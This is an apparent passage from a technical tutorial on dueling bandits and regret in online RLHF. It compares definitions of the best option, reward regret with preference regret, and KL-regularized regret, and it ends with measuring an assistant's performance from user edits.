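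The algorithm keeps one candidate and compares it in turn with every remaining option. It drops any option that clearly loses to the candidate and replaces the candidate with any option that clearly beats it. Once a single option remains, the algorithm shows it as both options in every later round. The probability of ending with the wrong option is at most 1/T, so this mistake adds only a constant to expected regret.

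A comparison adds no weak regret if it includes the best option, so the agent can keep testing that option against others. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, use this in an algorithm called Winner Stays. The current winner plays a match of several comparisons against a challenger, and whichever wins the match meets the next challenger. They prove that expected weak regret stays below a constant however long the agent runs, while expected strong regret under their second version of the algorithm grows as log T.

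A simplified version shows how the total can stop growing. Suppose that match number r ends when one style is r wins ahead. Worked examples beat brief answers in 57% of comparisons, so they have a 43% chance of losing match 1, a 6% chance of losing match 10 and a 0.4% chance of losing match 20. Over an endless series of matches, they lose only about two on average. The matches lengthen only in proportion to r, so the expected number of rounds that show no worked example is finite.

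Proven constant bounds on regret can still be very large. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) describes a 2025 algorithm, WSW-PE, whose weak regret is at most on the order of K log K/Δ⁶. With three options and a gap of 0.07, that is about 28 million, before multiplying by the unstated constant factor. Weak regret is at most 1 per round, so the bound is useless for runs with fewer rounds than that. WSW-PE also identifies the best option with high probability. The 2026 paper uses a single identification procedure for that task and for both weak and strong regret.

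### Four definitions of the best option

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option more than half the time. Real preferences don't always fit this model, and "best" can then mean several things. Bengs and colleagues call the Condorcet winner the natural definition of "best" but point out that one may not exist.

The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the other options, and the Copeland winner beats the largest number of them. The von Neumann winner is a rule for picking an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option beats the random pick more than half the time. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, note that a von Neumann winner always exists and that it extends the Condorcet winner.

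These definitions can disagree even with three options. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both others. But A's average win rate is 55%, while B's is (45% + 95%)/2 = 70%, so B is the Borda winner.

| Option shown every round | Loss per round against the Condorcet winner | Loss per round in Borda score |
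|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.45 |

(In Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), an earlier version of the survey by Bengs and colleagues, the Borda score divides by the number of options instead of the number of opponents. This turns 0.15 into 0.10 but does not change the order.)

These exact percentages would arise if 55% of people ranked the options A, B, C, another 40% ranked them B, C, A, and the remaining 5% ranked them C, B, A. A is the first choice of the 55% and the last choice of everyone else, while B is nobody's last choice. An assistant that always shows A has no regret by the Condorcet standard, although it gives 45% of its users the option they like least.

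The Condorcet standard also treats B and C as equally bad, because A beats each of them 55% of the time. An agent that switches from B to C therefore incurs no extra regret, even though people prefer B to C 95% of the time.

The Borda standard avoids this problem but depends on which options are on the list. Without C, A's average win rate is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, so A becomes the Borda winner. Adding an option that almost nobody wants can therefore change which of the other two an agent should show.

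Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to these preferences favor the Borda winner, whether they intend to or not. If every pair is compared equally often, the maximum likelihood fit reproduces each option's total number of wins, so B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 61% of the time, but B actually wins 45% of the time.

If preferences form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner. For example, A might beat B 55% of the time, B might beat C 65% of the time, and C might beat A 60% of the time. This can happen in a population even if each person has a consistent ranking.

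| Definition | Winner in the first example | Winner in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | A | None |
| Borda | B | B |
| Copeland | A | Three-way tie |
| von Neumann | A every time | A half the time, B a third, C a sixth |

By Copeland's count, every option in the cycle has one win, so an agent has no regret whichever it shows. The von Neumann winner gives a more demanding standard, but only with the right comparator. Measuring how often the random pick beats the agent's option would also give zero regret for every option, because the random pick wins exactly half its comparisons against each of A, B and C.

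A more useful comparator is the single option that would have won most often against what the agent showed over the whole run. By this measure, an agent that always shows B has a regret of 0.05 per round, because A would have beaten B 55% of the time. Showing the three options equally often gives a regret of 0.033 per round, with B as the comparator, and the von Neumann mixture has no regret. The mixture may not be good for an individual user, though, because she gets her least favorite option on some days only because other people disagree with her.

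The choice of winner also changes how hard the problem is. Yue and colleagues assume strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as clearly as B does. The first example violates this assumption, and such violations also matter for search engines. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims allow for them by relaxing the assumption by a factor γ. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the regret bound grows as γ⁷. The first example needs γ = 0.45/0.05 = 9, which makes the bound about 4.8 million times larger. A later algorithm, Relative UCB, needs only a Condorcet winner and has regret on the order of K² + K log T, with a constant that depends on the gaps.

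Learning the Borda winner can cause more regret. In the first example, B has the higher score only because it does so well against C, so the agent can't discover B's advantage without showing C, which has a Borda gap of 0.45. Each such comparison adds about as much regret as a question with a fixed penalty. By the same argument as for those questions, worst-case average regret in Borda score grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

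*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies Condorcet and Borda regret when the agent shows several options at once. If the agent learns only which option won, its Borda estimates have to give extra weight to results from options it rarely shows. These estimates get noisier as the agent shows poor options less often, so it has to keep showing them.

### Preference regret and reward regret

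All the losses above are differences in the probability of winning a comparison. If the person's choices depend on underlying rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, regret can also be measured in reward. In the four-round run, the average reward lost in each round was 0.4, 0.25, 0.15 and 0, for a total of 0.8. This is about four times the average preference regret of 0.19, because the logistic function has a slope of 1/4 when the rewards are equal.

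The ratio holds only for small gaps. Preference regret can never exceed 0.5 a round, whereas reward regret has no such limit.

| Reward gap | Better option wins | Preference regret | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.07 | 410 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.45 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.50 | 2,200,000 |

The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. Suppose one agent shows the best option in nine rounds out of ten and an option with a reward gap of 10 in the remaining round. Its average regret per round is 1 in reward but only 0.05 in preference. A second agent that always shows an option with a gap of 0.3 has lower reward regret (0.3) but higher preference regret (0.07). The first agent ranks better on preference regret even though its rare failures are very large.

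The last column shows why large rewards make learning slow. When one option wins almost every time, the agent learns very little about the size of the reward gap from another win. Once the gap is large, each extra unit multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e (2.7), which is why many guarantees for learning from comparisons contain exponential constants.

How much this matters depends on which options the agent compares. For example, two good answers might have rewards of 10 and 10.3, and a poor one a reward of 0. The good answers beat the poor one 99.9955% and 99.9966% of the time, and the agent would need about 2.3 million comparisons of each to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. If the agent compares the good answers with each other, the better one wins 57% of the time, and about 180 comparisons are enough.

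*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that the exponential dependence on the reward range is a real weakness of earlier algorithms, not just of their analysis. The problem is relevant to language models because, in many comparisons, one response wins almost every time. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the dependence might be unavoidable. The paper presents an algorithm that it describes as the first without this dependence, but the guarantee covers the number of samples needed to find a good policy, not the regret during learning.

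An exponential factor can also have other sources. For example, the bound on KL-regularized regret in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains exp(2η), where η balances the reward against the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

### Comparing whole sequences of actions

An assistant that books a trip takes many actions before the user can judge the result. She may find it easier to compare two complete attempts than to judge each step. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extends the dueling bandit to this case. In each round, the agent chooses two policies and runs each for H steps. The user then says which of the two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) she prefers.

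In this setting, each trajectory has a score, and the user's choice between two trajectories follows the Bradley–Terry model applied to their scores. The score is a weighted sum of d features, and the agent knows the features but not the weights. Because the features can describe the whole trajectory, the score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for individual steps. For example, a cheap flight and a hotel near an airport might each be good choices but make a bad trip together if the flight lands at a different airport.

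Score regret is the best policy's expected score minus the average expected score of the two policies the agent runs. Preference regret replaces the score difference between the best policy and each of those two policies with the probability that the best policy beats it, minus one half. If the features and the weights each have length at most 1, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that preference regret is between 0.13 and 0.5 times score regret, so one is sublinear exactly when the other is.

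This result depends on defining the preference between two policies as the logistic function of the difference in their average scores. That isn't the same as how often a person would prefer a trajectory from one policy to a trajectory from the other. Suppose a safe policy always scores 0, while a risky one scores 10 in one run out of five and −1 in the others. The risky policy has a higher average score, 1.2, so it wins 77% of the time under this definition. But a person comparing actual trajectories would prefer the risky one only about 42% of the time. An agent that tried to win as many trajectory comparisons as possible would choose the safe policy and have linear score regret.

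Their algorithm estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and keeps every policy that might still be the best. From these, it runs the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions where the weights are uncertain. If the agent already knows how its actions affect the environment, the main term in the regret bound is on the order of

κ × d × √T,

where κ is the largest value of one over the slope of the logistic function. This constant is about 10 if scores can differ by up to 2 and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

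If the agent also has to learn how the environment works, the bound has two more terms, on the order of H^(3/2) × √(SAdTH) and HS × √(AdTH), for S situations and A actions. In an example with 10 features, five steps, 100 situations, four actions and scores that differ by up to 2, the preference term after a million rounds is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the environment terms are about 1.6 million and 7.1 million. The agent can lose at most 2 million in that time, so the bound is too large to be informative, and it remains so until about 19 million rounds. Almost all of the bound in this example comes from learning about the environment rather than the person's preferences.

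Wang and colleagues ask how much harder it is to learn from comparisons than from rewards. They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that still fit the data give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the trajectory several times with a fixed reference trajectory and converts the trajectory's win rate into a reward.

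With this interface, an algorithm that tolerates small errors in rewards needs no more trials in the environment than it would with real rewards. The number of questions depends on how complex the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of trials. The guarantee covers only the final policy.

The guarantee requires the true reward function to belong to a known class. It also requires a known link function, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, with a slope of at least α. The bound on the number of questions grows as 1/α². Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the largest possible reward difference from 2 to 10 multiplies this bound by about 5 million. The reference trajectory comes from a random policy, so good trajectories may beat it almost every time, as in the comparisons with the poor answer above, and the slope is small there.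 The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contain little noise, and a more careful calculation suggests growth closer to 1/α.

The agent needs some assumption about the link function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, or if the person always picks the better trajectory, comparisons may not identify the best policy. Suppose the person always prefers trajectory X to Y and Y to Z. One policy always produces Y, while another produces X half the time and Z half the time. If the rewards for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.9 and 0, the first policy is better, but if they are 1, 0.1 and 0, the second is. The person's answers are the same in both cases, so any agent has linear regret for at least one of the two sets of rewards.

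For preferences that don't come from any reward, Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner among policies. They treat the problem as a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the trajectory that the person prefers. An equilibrium gives the von Neumann winner. If the person's preference depends only on how each trajectory ends, the players can learn independently with existing algorithms for rewards that an adversary may change. If it depends on the whole trajectory, the players need a more general algorithm that also learns a model of the environment.

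## Regret in repeated training of language models

Online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting comparisons from each new version of a language model, is a large dueling bandit, because the system decides which responses people see while it is still learning what they prefer. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives, and the system samples two responses to it.
2. A person picks the response she prefers.
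3. The system refits its reward model to all the comparisons so far, usually by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The system updates its policy to score well on the new reward model.

In step 4, the system also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it was before any training on comparisons. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that training without this penalty can be unstable and can make the model worse at things it could already do, such as solving math problems. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence between the two policies,

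KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), summed over the responses a.

It is zero if the policies are identical and large if π often gives responses that π₀ rarely gives. The regularized objective for a policy is

J(π) = average reward under π − (1/η) × KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(η × R(a)) / Z,

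where R(a) is the reward of response a and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (The IPO update described earlier has the same form, with average win rates in place of rewards.) During training, the system uses its estimated rewards in this formula. With the true rewards, the formula gives the regularized optimum, π*.

KL-regularized regret is the sum over rounds of J(π*) − J(πₜ), where πₜ is the policy in round t. An identity that Kang proves makes it easier to interpret:

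J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) × KL(π‖π*).

KL-regularized regret therefore measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the regularized optimum, which itself gives some inferior responses.

### Three measures of the same policy

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and η is 1. The regularized optimum picks the better response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Its expected reward is therefore about 0.27 below the maximum each round, so its regret in plain reward grows linearly and reaches about 2,700 after 10,000 rounds. Its KL-regularized regret is zero because that regret is measured against this same policy. Its temperature-zero regret is also zero because the reward model ranks the better response first.

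The three measures also differ when the reward model gets the gap of 1 wrong:

| Estimated gap | Better response chosen | Loss in plain reward | KL-regularized regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Extremely large | 100% | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

Overestimating the gap gives the user the better response more often but increases KL-regularized regret. A policy that picks at random has a KL-regularized regret of 0.12, and a policy that always gives her the better response has a higher regret.

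This makes sense if the penalty represents something she values. The reference policy may have abilities that the reward model does not score, in which case J could reflect her interests better than the reward model alone. But if the reward already includes everything she cares about, the penalty is only a training tool, and her actual loss is the loss in reward alone.

Temperature-zero regret can differ just as much from what she experiences. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse response 90% of the time. With the correct gap and η = 1, the tilted policy still gives the worse response 77% of the time, yet both KL-regularized and temperature-zero regret are zero. The reward model's top-ranked response isn't the policy's most likely one. A system can give her the top-ranked response only if it scores the candidates with the reward model and shows her the one with the highest score.

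### Why KL-regularized regret grows slowly

In an ordinary bandit, a small error in the estimated rewards can make the agent choose a slightly worse option, and the loss can be as large as the error. Errors shrink like 1/√t, so losses of this size add up to order √T over T rounds.

With the penalty, a small error shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly. The objective is flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. In the two-response case, overestimating the gap by 0.1 loses about 0.001 a round, and overestimating it by 0.01 loses about 0.00001. Squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so the total loss grows roughly in proportion to ln T.

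In the two-response case, suppose the system samples one response from its current policy and the other from the reference policy, and the two differ in half of the rounds. After t rounds, the system has about t/2 useful comparisons, and its KL-regularized regret in the next round is roughly 1/t. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds then adds only about 2.3 to the cumulative regret.

Zhao and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for a learner that sees a noisy numerical reward for one response per round. Their algorithm adds an allowance to each estimated reward, as UCB1 does, and the allowance is larger for responses that are unlike those it has already tried. (They call it KL-UCB, but it isn't the algorithm of that name by Garivier and Cappé.) Its KL-regularized regret is at most on the order of

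η × d × log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how often a new prompt and response can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, d itself grows roughly like log T, so the bound is then a power of log T. If the system takes H actions before the end of a task, the bound gains a factor of H².

This result applies to numerical rewards, which Zhao and colleagues chose because recent training of reasoning models often uses a direct signal, such as whether an answer is correct. They expect the result to extend readily to comparisons.

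*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* covers learning from comparisons. Its greedy algorithm fits the reward model and uses the estimates as they are, without needing an allowance for uncertainty. In most bandit problems, a greedy agent can permanently abandon the best option after a few unlucky results. Here the penalty prevents that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy gives every response at least exp(−η) times its reference probability. With η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 5% of the time keeps a probability of at least 1.8%, so the system continues to test it.

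The protection is much weaker when η is large. With η = 10, the same response could fall to a probability of about 1 in 440,000. The greedy algorithm's regret bound is also logarithmic in T, but as the theorem states it, it has a factor of exp(η) where the bound for numerical rewards has a factor of η.

The paper's simulations used η = 1, where exp(η) is only about 2.7, so they provide little evidence about weak penalties. With six possible responses and five features per prompt, the greedy algorithm's regret grew about as fast as that of more cautious methods, and its total was slightly higher.

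The same bound holds when preferences don't come from a reward. In this setting, the policy plays a game against an opponent, each tries to produce the response people prefer, and the KL penalty applies to both. The comparator is the game's equilibrium, which is a version of the von Neumann winner softened by the KL penalty. Regret is how far the policy falls below the equilibrium value against its most effective opponent. The best earlier bound for this setting was on the order of √T.

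### From KL-regularized regret to plain reward

The logarithmic bounds hold for every set of true rewards, even when the reward gaps between responses are tiny. They are consistent with the √T lower bound for ordinary bandits because they measure regret against a different comparator. When two responses have nearly the same reward, the regularized optimum picks each about half the time, so a learner that can't tell them apart has almost no KL-regularized regret.

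A user who cares only about plain reward needs a further step. The regularized optimum does at least as well on the objective J as a policy that always gives the best response, so

plain regret ≤ KL-regularized regret + T × ln(1/π₀(best))/η,

where π₀(best) is the reference policy's probability of the best response. For a fixed η, the last term is linear in T. A designer can weaken the penalty for a longer horizon, but this makes the other term larger. With the numerical-reward bound, which is proportional to η, the best choice is an η on the order of √T, and plain regret is then also on the order of √T, ignoring logarithms. With the greedy bound, η can't be much larger than ln T before exp(η) becomes too large, so the guarantee on plain regret is only on the order of T/ln T. This is barely sublinear.

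### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

A learner can rank two responses correctly long before it can estimate precisely how much better one is than the other. Kang uses this fact to prove that the greedy loop's temperature-zero regret stays below a constant, no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

The two-response case shows why. Suppose again that one response comes from the current policy and the other from the uniform reference policy. The reward model ranks the responses wrongly only when the worse one has won more of their comparisons. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected number of wrongly ranked rounds is finite even over an endless run. A random-walk calculation gives about 4.7 such rounds if the system breaks ties at random. Each adds 1 to the temperature-zero regret, so the expected total never exceeds about 4.7, while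 KL-regularized regret keeps growing like ln T.

The first version of Kang's paper, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, attributed all the logarithmic growth in regret after a finite number of rounds to the policy's deliberate randomness. The two-response case shows that this is wrong, because the regularized optimum is also random but has no KL-regularized regret. The growth comes from remaining errors in the policy's probabilities. The current version drops the claim and attributes logarithmic bounds partly to the harder task of recovering the whole randomized policy.

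The constant grows as the reward gap Δ shrinks. By the same calculation, expected temperature-zero regret is about 40 for a gap of 0.1 and 400 for a gap of 0.01. It grows roughly as 4/Δ, so no single constant bounds the regret for every gap.

Kang therefore assumes a margin. The learner has a class of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. Under each candidate, the best response to almost every prompt must score higher than every other response by at least some fixed amount. Kang defends this assumption partly on the practical ground that people can't reliably tell apart responses of nearly equal quality, so a designer may treat them as equivalent.

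This is a strong assumption, because it makes the theorem informative only if the candidate reward functions form separate groups with nothing in between. With most linear or neural reward models, a designer can change one candidate gradually into another without leaving the class. If the two disagree about the best response to a prompt, the leading responses must tie at some point during the change, which the margin doesn't allow. All the functions in such a class must therefore agree on the best responses, which leaves the learner nothing to find out.

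Kang also ran a simulation with six possible responses, 200 rounds and 50 runs for each value of η (1, 2 and 3). Temperature-zero regret per round fell to nearly zero well before round 100, and the cumulative total leveled off.

The simulation is a favorable case. Kang's program generated random problems until one, the 47th, had a gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. Its smallest gap was 0.27 and its average was 1.9, so people would prefer the best response to the runner-up about 87% of the time on a typical prompt. As Kang points out, the class of reward functions that the learner fitted violated the margin assumption, because it included one that gives every response the same reward.

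A flat curve between rounds 100 and 200 is also weak evidence that regret has stopped growing for good, because cumulative regret that grows like ln T would rise by only 0.7 over those rounds.

The paper also plots results for online direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. With exact fitting, DPO is equivalent to the method that uses a reward model for pairs of responses. The DPO curves come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence.

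### How large the constant can be

Kang's bound contains a factor that grows at least as fast as exp(8ηB) for comparisons of two responses. B is the largest amount by which any candidate reward differs from its average under the reference policy. The factor is about 3,000 when ηB is 1 and about 9 million when ηB is 2.

The current policy may give a particular response up to exp(2ηB) times less often than the reference policy does. An informative pair of responses may therefore be up to exp(4ηB) times rarer, and the proof uses a general inequality that squares this factor to exp(8ηB).

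The theorem's bound is far from tight. Suppose the system has two candidate reward functions for the two-response case, one favoring the first response by a gap of 1 and the other favoring the second by the same gap. Both responses now come from the current policy, as in Kang's loop. With η = 1, so that ηB is 0.5, the expected temperature-zero regret over an endless run is about 6, but the bound is about 900,000.

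Even so, the true regret grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. With η = 10, the current policy gives its top-ranked response 99.995% of the time, so the system compares two different responses only once in about 11,000 rounds. After the first round, the reward model has a 38% chance of ranking the wrong response first, because it has at most one informative comparison to learn from. If it does, the user gets the worse response in nearly every round until the next informative comparison. The expected temperature-zero regret over an endless run is about 23,000 (the theorem's bound is about 4 × 10²¹). This is still a constant, but the regret is effectively linear over any horizon shorter than several thousand rounds.

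Such weak penalties are realistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best values of 1/η for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were around 0.01 and 0.02, so η was about 50 to 100. With η = 50, a reward gap of only 0.2 makes a policy as one-sided as the one in the example above, if rewards are on a comparable scale.

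A developer can greatly reduce this risk by collecting many comparisons from the reference policy before the first update, so that the loop rarely starts with the wrong ranking. Continuing to draw the second response from the reference policy also works in this example. The two responses then differ in half of the rounds for any η, and the expected total stays at about 4.7.

### When optimism leads to the wrong comparisons

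Optimism, the principle behind UCB1's allowance for rarely tested options, is the standard remedy for a learner that stops testing too early. Li and Yan show that optimism can fail when people only compare responses. They criticize how three published methods, VPO, XPO and SELM, choose pairs of responses.

VPO chooses a reward model that fits the comparisons well and predicts a large improvement over a fixed policy, called the calibration policy. It then samples both responses from the resulting policy. In one of Li and Yan's examples, response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy produces A more than half the time.

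With probability 4/9, neither of the first two sampled responses is A, so VPO has no data on A. Since the calibration policy mostly gives A, VPO gets the largest estimated improvement over that policy by assuming that A is very poor and that B or C is very good. The new policy then samples B and C almost exclusively, and comparing them with each other doesn't show how either compares with A.

Li and Yan prove that VPO then has at least a 16% chance of losing at least 0.5 per round in the regularized objective for about exp(ηr)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the model allows. That is about 11,000 rounds if ηr is 10 and about 240 million if it is 20.

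One possible fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as doing this with the reference policy as the calibration policy. Using the reference policy this way fails if it is poor. Suppose it gives a response with reward 0 in 99.8% of cases, and two better responses, with rewards of 10 and 8, in 0.1% of cases each. Both better responses beat the poor one almost every time, so comparisons with it don't show which of the two is better.

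For this example, Li and Yan's theorem guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, the method loses at least 0.01 a round for 1,000 rounds, which implies an expected total loss of only about 0.16. The actual loss is larger. With η = 1, the two good responses are compared in only about 0.1% of rounds, and the poor response beats one of them in about 0.02%. A rough calculation gives about a 31% chance that neither happens in the first 1,000 rounds. In that case, the method has no evidence about which good response is better, and it loses about 0.43 a round.

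This problem doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which also relies on comparisons with the reference policy. That paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no response then wins more than 73% of its comparisons, so every comparison of two different responses is informative.

Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one. As the policy improves, so does the response it has to beat, and the comparisons stay informative. They prove that KL-regularized regret is at most on the order of

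T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

with a multiplier that grows only polynomially with the number of responses and the largest reward. A poorly matched reference policy adds another factor, which is small when the penalty is weak.

| η | Growth rate | At T = 1,000,000, without the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.67 | 10,000 |
| 10 | T^0.52 | 1,400 |
| 50 | T^0.505 | 1,100 |

When the penalty is strong, this rate is much worse than the greedy algorithm's logarithmic bound, because the exponential factor in that bound then has little effect. When the penalty is weak, avoiding the exponential factor matters far more than the growth rate. Li and Yan conjecture that, with comparisons, any method without an exponential factor must have a worse rate in T.

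Without the KL penalty, KL-regularized regret becomes plain regret, and the bound is on the order of (A^(3/2)r^(3/2) + A²r) × √T for A responses, a largest reward of r, and T rounds. With 10 responses and a largest reward of 10, the bound falls below the highest possible loss after about 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorems cover only a single repeated choice without prompts, and Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work.

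### Which responses count

A user who compares two responses sees both of them, but these papers don't charge for both.

| Analysis | First response | Second response | What regret counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Current policy | None | Current policy |
| *Greedy Sampling* | Current policy | Reference policy | Current policy |
| Kang | Current policy | Current policy | The response the reward model ranks first, shown or not |
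| Li and Yan | Current policy | Previous policy | Current policy |

Leaving the second response out of the regret matters most when that response comes from the reference policy, which never improves. In the two-response case with η = 1, the reference policy has a KL-regularized regret of 0.12 a round. If regret were averaged over both responses, the reference policy would contribute 0.06 a round, or about 600 over 10,000 rounds, while the current policy's total regret over those rounds is on the order of 10. Counting the second response therefore makes regret grow linearly, despite the logarithmic guarantee for the current policy.

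Li and Yan's rate also holds when both responses in each round count toward regret. Each policy supplies one response in the round when it is current and one in the next round, as the previous policy, so counting both at most doubles the total, apart from the initial policy's loss.

In Kang's loop, temperature-zero regret stops growing once the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. But with η = 1, the policy continues to show people the worse response about 27% of the time, however long the loop runs, and in about 7% of rounds both responses in the pair are the worse one.

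Whether the second response should count depends on who compares the two. Leaving it out matters little if paid testers make the comparison, or if a user keeps the better of two drafts. But if a user acts on advice from the worse response, counting only one policy understates her loss.

### What language-model experiments measure

None of these papers reports cumulative regret for an actual language model. The greedy-sampling paper and Kang report simulations with six responses, and Li and Yan present only theory. Zhao and colleagues cite results from real models as a sign that models learn quickly under KL-regularized training. Among these results, a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, and strong open chatbots were trained on fewer than 100,000 samples.

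Such figures describe how much data a developer needs to reach a good final model, which is closer to sample complexity than to cumulative regret. Two runs with the same figures can have very different losses along the way. Suppose two training runs each use 50,000 comparisons and finish with a 70% win rate against the same baseline. The first jumps from 50% to 70% after 10,000 comparisons, and the second does so after 40,000. If users receive one response for each comparison, the first run gives them about 6,000 more responses that beat the baseline.

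A plot of win rate against the number of comparisons would show the difference in regret between two training runs. It can't show either run's total regret, because nobody knows the best achievable win rate for a language model, but that unknown cancels out when the two runs are compared. The developers would need to measure the responses that people received during training. A win rate from separate test prompts could miss losses on the prompts that users sent, and it leaves out any second response that the system drew from another policy.

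## Estimating regret from feedback that may be wrong

A researcher running a simulation can calculate regret exactly because they choose the reward in advance. Outside a simulation, nobody records the reward, so a developer has to use users' ratings, comparisons and corrections to estimate how much they have lost through an assistant's mistakes. If the assistant learned from the same feedback, an error in the feedback can make it choose worse responses and hide the resulting loss from the developer.

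### Counting users' edits

Users often correct an assistant's email draft before sending it, simply because they need a good email. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use these corrections to measure the assistant's performance. In each round, the agent writes a response, the user edits it, and the agent incurs an edit cost equal to the distance between the two versions. The experiments use Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other) divided by the length of the agent's response. A cost of 1 means the user made about as many word changes as the response had words. The cumulative edit cost is the sum over all T rounds.

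Regret compares the agent's edit cost with that of the best policy. Misra and colleagues use KL-regularized regret, with an expected edit cost to minimize instead of a reward to maximize. A developer can observe the edit costs but not what the regularized optimum would have achieved, so cumulative edit cost alone doesn't give the regret. As with win rates, the unknown optimum cancels when the developer compares the regret of two agents that serve the same users.

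The experiments compared five agents that summarized articles or wrote emails. Their users were simulated by a language model with a hidden list of preferences for each type of article, such as a question-and-answer style. A "strong" user corrected every violation of the list, while a "weak" user corrected only a random selection. The agents learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails and then served a strong user for 200 rounds. Multiplying the reported averages by 200 gives these cumulative edit costs:

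| Agent | Summaries, strong user's logs | Summaries, weak user's logs | Emails, strong user's logs | Emails, weak user's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 189 | 189 | 102 | 98 |
| Imitates the edited text | 108 | 186 | 83 | 91 |
| Learns to prefer the edited text to the original (DPO) | 216 | 165 | 67 | 67 |
| Trains on both objectives | 42 | 72 | 69 | 97 |
| Chooses among the three trained policies during use | 55 | 88 | 84 | 75 |

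For summaries, training on both objectives saved the user the equivalent of rewriting about 147 whole drafts over 200 rounds. When DPO learned from the strong user's summaries, it tended to repeat text until it ran out of space. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before counting edits, but DPO still did worse than no training.

The last agent treats the three trained policies as options in a bandit and uses a UCB rule to pick one in each round. In the first column, it incurred about 14 units more than the best of the three. This difference is an observable form of cumulative regret, measured against the best available policy instead of the unknown optimum. The measure is noisy, since in the third column the agent incurred slightly more than any of the three policies, probably because there were only three runs.

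Misra and colleagues highlight the bandit's low worst-case gap, meaning its largest shortfall from the best agent across the four settings. They report a gap of 0.159 per round, nearly the same as the 0.161 for training on both objectives. They leave testing the method with human users to future work.

### What edits miss

Suppose a 100-word email has the wrong meeting time and is too casual. The user changes 30 words to fix the tone but overlooks the time, so the edit cost is 0.30 and doesn't reflect the error that makes her miss the meeting. Correcting the time would have added only 0.01, so the edit cost would have understated the error's importance even if she had caught it.

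An unedited draft has a cost of zero whether the user found it perfect, was in a hurry, or gave up and wrote her own email elsewhere. The measure also omits the time she spends checking a correct draft. Because it divides by the length of the response, an agent can lower its measured cost by adding harmless filler that she leaves in. Ten corrections give a cost of 0.20 in a 50-word draft but 0.05 in a 200-word one.

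The theory of Misra and colleagues also defines the best policy by edit cost, so it doesn't count an error that users overlook as a loss. It assumes that edits tend to move a response toward the ones the best policy favors. If users regularly turn correct statements into false ones, the false version becomes the target under this assumption.

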